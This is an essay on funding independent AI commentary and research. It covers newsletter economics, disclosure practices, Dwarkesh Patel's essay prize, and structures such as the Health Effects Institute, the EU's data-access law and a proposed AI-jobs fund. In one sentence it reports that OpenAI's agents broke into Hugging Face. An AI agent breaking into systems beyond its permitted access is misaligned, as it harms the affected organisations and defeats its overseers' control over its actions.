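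Independent work can end abruptly when a funder closes, whereas a professor who loses a grant usually still has a salary. Aceso Under Glass' *Please support this blog (with money)* (2024) is an appeal to readers from a researcher whose biggest grant-maker, Lightspeed, no longer existed and whose other past funders were a poor fit for the next projects.

### Five writers and publications

Mowshowitz's articles are free to read. Readers can pay for a subscription, but it doesn't give them any extra articles. He also works as a consultant for $1,000 an hour, or $500 for non-commercial projects that he considers clearly worthwhile. Clients can use the time to commission a post, which takes him about three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so one could cost $1,500 to $3,000. He doesn't specify in his terms whether he labels commissioned posts.

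According to Jenn's *Notes on Patronage* (2026), anonymous patrons support Mowshowitz's full-time writing. Readers therefore can't tell whether any patron works for a company he covers. There is no sign that a patron has influenced a post, and the arrangement may give him more freedom than a named funder with a communications department would.

Dwarkesh Patel now earns well from advertising on his podcast, but he started with very little. In a 2024 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that when he finished college, a listener asked what it would cost for him to work on the show full-time for six months. Patel asked for $10,000, which he thought was a lot because he was living with his parents in Texas. For two years he was always about two months from quitting, and his backer later half-joked that the grant was one of his biggest regrets. The show now has more than 1.4 million YouTube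 subscribers. In *Sponsor the podcast*, Patel names Google and the AI data company Labelbox as long-term sponsors.

Casey Newton left the technology site The Verge in 2020 to start Platformer, a newsletter about technology and democracy. By September 2025 it had thousands of paying subscribers and 200,000 free ones, and over five years it had funded five jobs, one of them part-time (Platformer). Platformer reported earning nearly $100,000 in its fourth year from a single weekly advert. Its *Ethics Policy* bars companies it covers from advertising and bars its staff from doing paid consulting or speaking for them. Newton's fiancé is a software engineer at Anthropic. Platformer discloses this in an email to every new subscriber and at the start of the interview with Edwards.

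Transformer, a publication about AI for decision-makers, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and has no advertising. The Tarbell Center publishes it, so the dispute over Tarbell's donors also applies to Transformer. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover and promises a disclosure in any story about a funder. It also states that the publication starts from the view that transformative AI may be close and could be dangerous. Coefficient has funded AI safety for similar reasons, so it would not need to press the editors to take the risk seriously.

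ChinaTalk accepts only unrestricted funding, which lets it choose its own topics but has limited its hiring. ChinaTalk (2025) names its supporters, who include advertisers, Schmidt Futures and Evan Hubinger. This lets readers take into account that Hubinger works at Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese AI companies that ChinaTalk covers.

A sixth writer, Timothy B. Lee, gives the most complete disclosure. His *Disclosure Statement* (2026) lists every source of financial support he has had since 2008. His newsletter, Understanding AI, has provided more than 90 percent of his income since the start of 2024, and he has no outside donors or investors. The others could publish similar lists, though Mowshowitz would need his patrons' consent.

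### What each kind of money rewards

| Income | Example sums | How long it lasts | Who can live on it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | About $100 a reader each year | Until readers cancel | Writers who already have a large audience | Scoops and popular subjects |
| Sponsorship | Nearly $100,000 a year for a weekly advert | One advert or campaign at a time | Writers whose readers have money to spend | An audience that companies want to reach |
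| Journalism fellowship | Up to $50,000 | 12 months | Early-career reporters with modest costs | Work that leads to the next job |
| Reporting grant | $1,000–15,000 | One project | People with another income | A convincing proposal |
| Personal grant or gift | $10,000 | Six months, in Patel's case | People with savings or very low costs | A good relationship with one patron |
| Prize | $4,000–10,000 in Patel's contest | One payment | People who can first work unpaid | An essay the judges like |
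| Academic post | Salary not disclosed | As long as the job | People who already have the post | Whatever the university promotes people for |

A writer needs a lot of free readers to live on subscriptions. Newton started with 24,000, and about 5 percent of them paid, half the rate that the newsletter platform Substack had led him to expect. At $100 a year each, those 1,200 subscribers would bring in $120,000, or $108,000 after Substack's 10 percent cut. At the same rate and price, a writer with 2,000 free readers would get $9,000. Newton told Brian Morrissey that he had written a daily newsletter for three years before he left The Verge, which let him take his email list with him.

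Newsletters also have to replace readers who cancel. Platformer lost 3 to 4 percent of its paying customers a month in its first year, Newton wrote for Nieman Lab. At that rate, a newsletter with 1,000 paying readers would need 30 to 40 new ones every month to stay the same size. Newton called it "a hits business" because Platformer grew when he reported from inside companies in crisis and stood still the rest of the time. Four years later, he still found that revenue followed scoops, but writing three issues a week left him too little time to find them.

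The political scientist Henry Farrell doesn't charge for his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. One reason he gives, in *Why this is not a paid newsletter*, is that writers who need readers' money drift towards the same topics as everyone else. He can publish 4,000 words on an odd subject because a university pays his salary. Subscriptions are therefore unlikely to fund work on neglected questions, such as whether years of talking to a chatbot change people's friendships. The great advantage of subscriptions is that a writer doesn't depend much on any single reader. If an angry executive cancels, Newton loses about $100.

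Writers can reduce the risk by combining several sources of income. Garbage Day, a newsletter about internet culture, was bringing in close to $1 million a year from subscriptions, advertising, live events and consulting. But each new source also adds people the writer may not want to upset.

Sponsors can be much closer to the subject. Patel (2026) interviewed the analyst Dylan Patel (no relation) about the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic and their growing control of the world's computing power. One of the episode's sponsors was Grok Bot, a product of their competitor xAI. The interviewer says he turns down most potential sponsors. In 2024, he found that each advert took him a day or more that he could have spent on research.

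Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* criticises Patel for treating AI with "wide-eyed wonder". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he was more interested in how they had done it than in the legal questions. His technical focus may have little to do with sponsors, since about two-thirds of his listeners are engineers or researchers and he has always liked technical detail. Ownership is a bigger worry than advertising. OpenAI, for example, bought another technology show, *TBPN*, for more than $100 million.

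Patel also invests in start-ups. He disclosed a stake in the chip company MatX when he interviewed its chief executive in May 2026 (Patel). His investments seem a stronger reason for caution than the adverts, because he profits from a stake only if the company succeeds, while an advertiser pays him the same fee either way.

Fellowships and grants suit people who don't yet have an audience. The Tarbell Center runs a 12-month fellowship for early-career journalists, and in early 2025 it offered them up to $50,000 and nine months in a newsroom. It has supported more than 50 journalists, according to Manifund. One fellow works at Platformer, so donors now pay for some of the reporting at a publication that Newton set up to be funded by readers. A journalist can learn a subject in a year but can't follow a group of employers through the adoption of AI in that time.

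Jenn, who organises meetups for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, has had both institutional and personal funding. Her main funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, requires a report twice a year. A friend gave her $10,000 for more experimental events and asked only to remain anonymous. Jenn recommends institutional funders to beginners, who have to explain their work to get the money, and patrons to people who have learned what they do best. She warns that patrons also distort work, in ways that are harder to write about. That seems right, since few people will publicly criticise a friend who funds them.

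### The Dwarkesh Patel prize

In spring 2026 Patel offered $20,000 for essays of up to 1,000 words, with prizes of $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* explains that he really wanted to hire a research collaborator. A job advert would have brought him 1,000 CVs, and he didn't think they would show who could weigh up a lot of technical arguments. Entrants had to answer one of four questions:

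- Why had AI progress stayed fast, when the next stage of training seemed likely to need far more computing power for each improvement?
- How will the companies that build AI models make money, if each model soon needs a more expensive successor and customers can easily switch?
- What should the OpenAI Foundation do with its stake, then worth $180 billion?
- What should countries outside the AI supply chain, such as India or Nigeria, do now?

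More than 600 people entered, and the Dwarkesh Podcast published the three winning essays in full. Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on pandemic preparedness, won first place. Her essay proposes that the OpenAI Foundation spend $40–60 billion over ten years on stopping diseases from spreading through the air. The foundation would first test ultraviolet lamps that kill germs but are safe for people. It would promise to buy millions of them so that manufacturers invest, install them in hospitals and schools, and eventually hand the programme to governments. Pannu, who sits on the board of Blueprint Biosecurity, wants its director to run the first stage. Patel noted her board seat when he introduced her.

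Ege Erdil, who came second, advised poorer countries to remove legal obstacles to automation, cut taxes on capital and keep their politics stable. He expects most governments to do the opposite. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up whose aim is "the full automation of the economy" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Mechanize, Inc*). His advice would suit his company, though he may have started it because he already held these views.

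Patel is an investor in Mechanize. He disclosed this when he interviewed Erdil in 2025, but the announcement of the winners doesn't mention it. Nothing suggests that the investment affected the result, and a private prize can go to anyone its founder likes. But a sentence in the announcement disclosing the investment would have let readers judge for themselves whether it mattered.

Michael Li, a master's student in public policy at Harvard, took third place with a comparison between AI companies and Hong Kong's railway, which pays for new lines by developing property around its stations. Li suggests that AI companies could similarly own some of the things their models make valuable.

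The result is weak evidence about hidden talent. The top two already had good positions, and Erdil had been a guest on the show, but nobody outside the contest knows who the other entrants were. If 60 of 600 entrants had established positions and 540 did not, one in 30 of the established entrants would have won a prize, compared with one in 540 of the rest. Established people would clearly have done better, but dozens of unknown writers could still have come close. Patel could show whether they did by publishing the backgrounds of the best 50 entrants without their names.

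The contest was probably a bargain as a way to hire someone. Six hundred essays of 1,000 words take about 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and Patel saw how each entrant reasons. But it was a poor way to pay for research. If each entrant spent ten hours on an essay, together they worked 6,000 hours, or about three full-time years, and all but three of them earned nothing. The prize also rewarded finding a good argument quickly, so a funder can learn little from it about who could collect data for a year and accept a dull result at the end.

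Patel's first grant was $10,000 for six months. At that rate, the whole prize fund would have supported one beginner for a year if they, like Patel, lived with their parents.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving awarded larger prizes, totalling $225,000, in a contest for essays about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The judges chose six winners from 135 entries, mostly by how much each essay changed their beliefs, and gave them $25,000 to $50,000 each. Patel attracted more than four times as many entries with less than a tenth of the money, but he had a shorter format, a huge audience and a job to offer. The top prize in 2023 could have supported a writer for a year, but it was paid only after the work was finished. The organisers also warned that another panel might have picked different winners.

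A commenter on Jenn's essay, who works at the grant platform Manifund, thinks effective altruist essay contests have "a terrible track record" of producing good work, and said so even while advertising Manifund's own essay prize. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a $3,000 contest on economic security. Contests remain popular with funders partly because essays take little work to judge.

### Could AI systems do the analysis?

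Patel chose his four questions because he had found AI models' answers to them unsatisfying. He complained that a model might list five plausible answers without the "context and taste" to identify the crucial factor and work out what follows from it. For example, a model asked about Nigeria could mention electricity, education, regulation, capital and political stability, but a minister would want to know which to fix first. Erdil's essay does better because Erdil argues that nothing else can happen in Nigeria until the electricity grid works.

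This was one person's opinion in the spring, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Patel didn't publish the answers that disappointed him, so nobody can check whether a newer model would do better. But the difficulty he describes may last longer than others. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody will know for years whether Pannu's plan for the OpenAI Foundation was good, so it is hard to train a model on such questions or measure its progress.

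One reader claimed, without offering proof, that an AI model wrote one of the three winning essays. The rules allowed entrants to use AI for research. If the claim were true, a model would have beaten almost 600 entries on a question Patel thought models answered badly. Otherwise, the claim shows how easily human writers can now lose credit for their own work.

A better test would mix essays by current models with the winning essays and a random selection of the other entries. Two separate panels would rank them without knowing who or what wrote each one. The second panel matters because a model's low score would mean little if the panels disagreed about the human essays.

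AI already does part of the work. Transformer uses it for research, drafting and editing, though its journalists remain responsible for the ideas and check the results. A writer who uses several AI agents could soon find, as Anthropic's staff did, that checking the agents' work limits how much they can do. Writers can also become dependent on AI companies in a new way, since one who uses Claude to analyse Anthropic relies on the company for part of the analysis.

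For now, AI seems most useful to independent writers for work they lack the time or staff to do. A model could check every quotation in one of Mowshowitz's posts against its source before he publishes, which he has no time to do himself. It could also help someone like Edwards analyse a public survey without a research assistant. It can't give either of them access to ADP's payroll records, or persuade a nervous employee to describe what is going wrong inside an AI company.

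## What arrangements could protect funded research from its funders?

A company that pays for research often gets some say over the topic, the data or the release of the results. Contracts, institutions and laws can separate the funding from that influence. The table estimates how much independence from AI companies each arrangement would give researchers if it were well run.

| Arrangement | Money | Data | Future employment | Permission to publish | Choice of topic |
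|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Contractual right to publish | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pooled fund with independent selection | Partly | No | No | Yes, if it must publish everything | Partly |
| Endowment | Yes, once it sells the donor's shares | No | Partly, if it pays for permanent posts | Yes | Mostly |
| Levy on AI companies | Partly | No | No | Depends who runs it | Depends who runs it |
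| Public grants | Yes | No | Partly, if they pay for permanent posts | Usually | Mostly |
| Legal access to company data | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |

None of these arrangements does much to keep job prospects from influencing research, because no rule can stop a young economist from hoping to work at an AI company.

### Disclosure and the right to publish

Full disclosure means that authors list every grant, job, fee and data agreement, so that readers can decide how far to trust the work. It is cheap and excludes nobody, but researchers remain just as dependent on their funders. It also relies on authors to judge which ties they should report. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received money or fellowships from the company, but only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged its funding. The comparison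 is rough, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals share a database of researchers' ties and retract papers whose authors hide them.

With a contractual right to publish, researchers don't need the funding company's approval to release their results. The company may check a draft for confidential information by a fixed date, after which the researcher can publish. Strauss and colleagues report that AI companies' partnerships with academics typically require the company's approval, so such a clause would be an improvement.

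Freedom to publish doesn't help researchers who never see the important data. Meta is giving four labs data on its teenage users in a project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research. The project uses registered reports, in which a journal approves the plan in advance and promises to publish whatever the researchers find. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the labs are not allowed to ask for the content that the teenagers saw. Without it, they could not make a finding like one by Meta's own researchers, that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body image issues, compared with 3.3 percent for others.

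### The Meta 2020 election studies

Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election is a well-documented test of the right to publish. The company, then called Facebook, promised not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions (Facebook, 2020).

Meta kept its promise to let the academics control the conclusions. Its executives were not supposed to see the first papers until a few weeks before publication. When Meta wanted to release its own statement before the papers came out, the academics' leaders objected and the company waited. But the academics couldn't control what Meta said afterwards. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented the studies as further evidence that the platforms' key features alone do little political harm. Tech Policy Press reported that the academics disputed this.

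The promise about questions held up less well. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Hendrix about a team that was refused data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, and that another team had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

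According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, Wagner found that Meta mostly kept its promises, but he also wrote that it "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers." He would prefer regulation to more such partnerships, with rules that give outsiders raw data and protect company researchers who share what they know.

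The partnership was also slow. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues released one of its papers in May 2025, four and a half years after the election. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies, and that regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects. This would be faster, but the companies would design the measurements, and outsiders would still have to check them.

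### The Health Effects Institute

A pooled fund takes money from several sponsors and lets independent experts choose the studies. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has done this for air pollution research since 1980. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) traces the institute's origin to a 1977 law that required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Distrust between the companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led to "dueling, defensive science". The two sides agreed to pay jointly for research that both could trust.

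The institute divides up the decisions as follows:

1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on an independent board.
2. The board appoints a Research Committee and a Review Committee without asking the sponsors.
3. The sponsors and other interested groups help to set priorities in a five-year plan.
4. The Research Committee invites proposals and selects the best, and the board approves the selection after checking the process.
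5. The Review Committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. The institute publishes all the results with the commentary, and takes no position on policy.

Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the institute a full report of every analysis. This duty is stronger than a right to publish because neither the sponsor nor the researcher can withhold a disappointing result.

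The institute's best-known case began with two 1990s studies, by Harvard researchers and the American Cancer Society, that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied on both for new air standards in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which Harvard refused to release because it had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters employed by an industry-backed group who wore white lab coats and carried signs that read "Harvard, release the data!"

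Harvard and the Cancer Society then asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis, according to the Health Effects Institute (2013). Its team got access to the data without making it public. The team audited a sample of the original data, recalculated the results, and tested whether they held up under other statistical models, according to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*. In 2000 the team confirmed the original findings, although the motor industry was one of the institute's two main sponsors and had little reason to welcome stricter air standards.

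The reanalysis could show that the calculations were sound, but people who opposed the air standards still opposed them. Republicans and the Trump administration continued to call the two studies flawed, and the Cato Institute describes a later fight over data transparency as "the latest battle in a decades-long war" over air standards.

The design may work partly because its sponsors want different things. The EPA would have been embarrassed if the reanalysis had failed, and industry did not welcome its success. A fund paid for only by AI companies would lack this balance. Coca-Cola and other food companies sponsor a pooled research network, the International Life Sciences Institute. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that the network has been heavily criticised for emphasising exercise over changes in diet as the answer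 to obesity.

The Health Effects Institute's sponsors can't change its results, but they can give it less money. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists an EPA grant of $25 million for 2015–2020. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists $15 million for the five years to August 2030, 40 percent less even before inflation. The institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that it spent $15.7 million in the year to June 2025, about $2.5 million more than it received. Its unrestricted reserves of $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending.

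### Endowments, levies and public grants

An endowment protects researchers from that kind of squeeze because the donor gives a lump sum and the research organisation lives on the returns. If the OpenAI Foundation turned its $250 million for work on jobs and economic security into an endowment that spent 4 percent a year, it would provide $10 million a year indefinitely. Spending the same money over five years would provide $50 million a year, at a time when the technology is changing fast and evidence is scarce. An endowment gives less protection if it keeps the donor's shares or lets the donor choose its board. Heiss and Freiling's list of long-term arrangements that researchers should watch closely includes a $500 million gift to Harvard for an AI institute from the charity of Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

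A levy makes payment compulsory, so a company can't punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money. Heiss and Freiling suggest independent agencies that would collect money from technology companies, run the calls for proposals and choose the projects. They give no example of such an agency at work, so it is hard to say how one would fail in practice. The rate could be very low. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, so a levy of 0.1 percent on that spending would raise about $44 million. By comparison, federal grants for research on misinformation averaged about $67 million a year during the Biden administration, or $267 million over four years.

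Public grants remain exposed to politics. In 2023 the EPA commissioned the US National Academies to advise on assessing the combined effects of pollution and other threats to health. The agency later ended the multi-year contract without public explanation, according to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA’s Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026). The Health Effects Institute had published its own guide to the subject in September 2025, which is a good reason to have more than one institution work on an important question.

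### The EU's right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to company data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers apply through a national regulator, disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and explain how they will protect the data. Their project must concern a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to democratic processes, fundamental rights or public health. If the regulator approves, the company must provide data it would otherwise keep private.

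The system has been slow to start. The EU passed the Act in 2022 but adopted the detailed rules on private data only in July 2025. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026, in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Heiss and Freiling cite early evidence that many platforms read the eligibility rules too narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason. The Act also does not define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets, which are of little use to someone who needs to read what people wrote.

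Pierri and colleagues explain that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help it takes to get data. The Act provides no money for this.

Article 40 now applies to at least one AI service. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds odd, though the Act has no category for large AI services. Pierri and colleagues had called chatbots a blind spot in the law, so its listing is progress.

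Economists may gain less from it than psychologists. A psychologist who studies whether teenagers become dependent on ChatGPT can cite public health, which is on the list of systemic risks. Unemployment isn't on the list, so an economist who wants to know whether firms use ChatGPT to replace junior staff would have a harder case to make. It is also unclear whether the search engine label covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search for anything, or the models that businesses build into their own software. The rules don't cover AI services with fewer users.

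### A fund for research on AI and jobs

A US fund for research on AI and jobs could combine the Health Effects Institute's governance with a stronger right to data. Suppose it has $20 million a year for five years. AI companies pay $8 million a year through a levy on revenue, the Labor Department pays $8 million, and foundations without large AI holdings pay $4 million. All the figures in this illustrative budget are invented:

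| Yearly spending | $ million |
|---|---|
| New studies | 10.0 |
| Secure data facility | 3.0 |
| Reviewing and repeating studies | 2.0 |
| Planning and choosing studies | 1.5 |
| Publication | 1.0 |
| Administration | 1.0 |
| Reserve | 1.5 |
| Total | 20.0 |

The studies budget could pay for eight large projects at $1 million each and ten small ones at $200,000 each. The fund would spend 35 cents on choosing and reviewing studies for every dollar it spent on them. The Health Effects Institute spent about 32 cents per dollar on choosing, managing and reviewing studies in its main programme in the year to June 2025.

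Suppose an economist wants to know whether call centres hire fewer beginners after they start using AI agents. The powers over the project would be divided like this:

- Who pays: the companies, the government and the foundations pay into one account, and none of them can direct money to a particular researcher.
- Who selects the topic: the board sets priorities every five years, after hearing from sponsors, workers and employers. A committee without sponsors chooses the studies, and keeps a quarter of the money for good ideas outside the priorities.
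- Who controls the data: a new law would require AI companies to give the fund a list of the kinds of records they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. The economist would analyse the companies' records alongside government employment data in the secure facility, and take away only the results.
- Who sees drafts: a separate review committee does. Companies whose records the study uses have 30 days to point out confidential information, and an independent privacy board decides whether they are right. Otherwise the sponsors read the study when the public does.
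- Who can end the money: nobody can for five years, because each sponsor pays its full share at the start. Sponsors decide in the fourth year whether to renew, so that researchers have time to find other support.

Payment in advance is important. If the Labor Department instead paid yearly and left after the first year, income would fall to $12 million. The facility, the reviews and the other running costs would still come to $8.5 million, leaving only $3.5 million for studies, even if nothing went into the reserve.

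The five years would cost $100 million. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have set aside $450 million between them for their own economic programmes, so the companies' $40 million share looks affordable.

Protection is still weakest against the influence of future jobs at AI companies. Committee members could agree not to work for an AI company for two years after they leave, but applying the same rule to every researcher would deter many good applicants. Researchers could instead disclose any job talks with AI companies, and the fund could apply METR's test of whether an informed outsider would trust the work materially less because of them.

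### Objections to the fund

Companies that have to pay a levy have good reason to try to influence the body that spends it. They could lobby for friendly board members, or push for research on retraining, which is useful but reveals little about their products. Even the best precedent, the Health Effects Institute, leaves sponsors some influence over topics, since its five-year plan responds to their needs. Balanced sponsorship might also fail for AI, because a government that wants its country to lead in the technology may want reassuring findings as much as the companies do. That would leave the foundations as the only counterweight.

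Public money makes the fund slow and politically exposed. The US government might refuse to pay five years in advance, because that would limit what the next administration can cut. In that case, a larger levy or a small endowment would be safer. To avoid long delays, the committee could decide on the ten small studies within weeks and keep the full procedure for the large ones.

The privacy objection is serious, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Heiss and Freiling warn that simple searches can re-identify users of social media. A secure facility like the one the US Census Bureau uses reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The fund could limit access further by giving most researchers only counts of work tasks, and allowing conversations to be read only when the research question requires it and users have agreed. The air pollution reanalysis shows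 that outsiders can check confidential records without publishing them.

Strict rules could also exclude most of the people who understand the subject. The academics in the Meta project could refuse the company's money because they had university resources for research assistants and a PR firm. Wagner pointed out that experts in many other places couldn't afford to do the same. The fund would avoid this problem by paying researchers itself. It could also let people with company ties advise its committees but not vote, as American heart specialists do when they write guidelines. Dubicka, Graham and colleagues (2025) argue in *Industry collaboration* that guidance for individual researchers isn't enough, and want shared research infrastructure and specialist ethical oversight for work with technology companies. A young researcher who gets a difficult request from a company's lawyers could then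 ask someone experienced for help.
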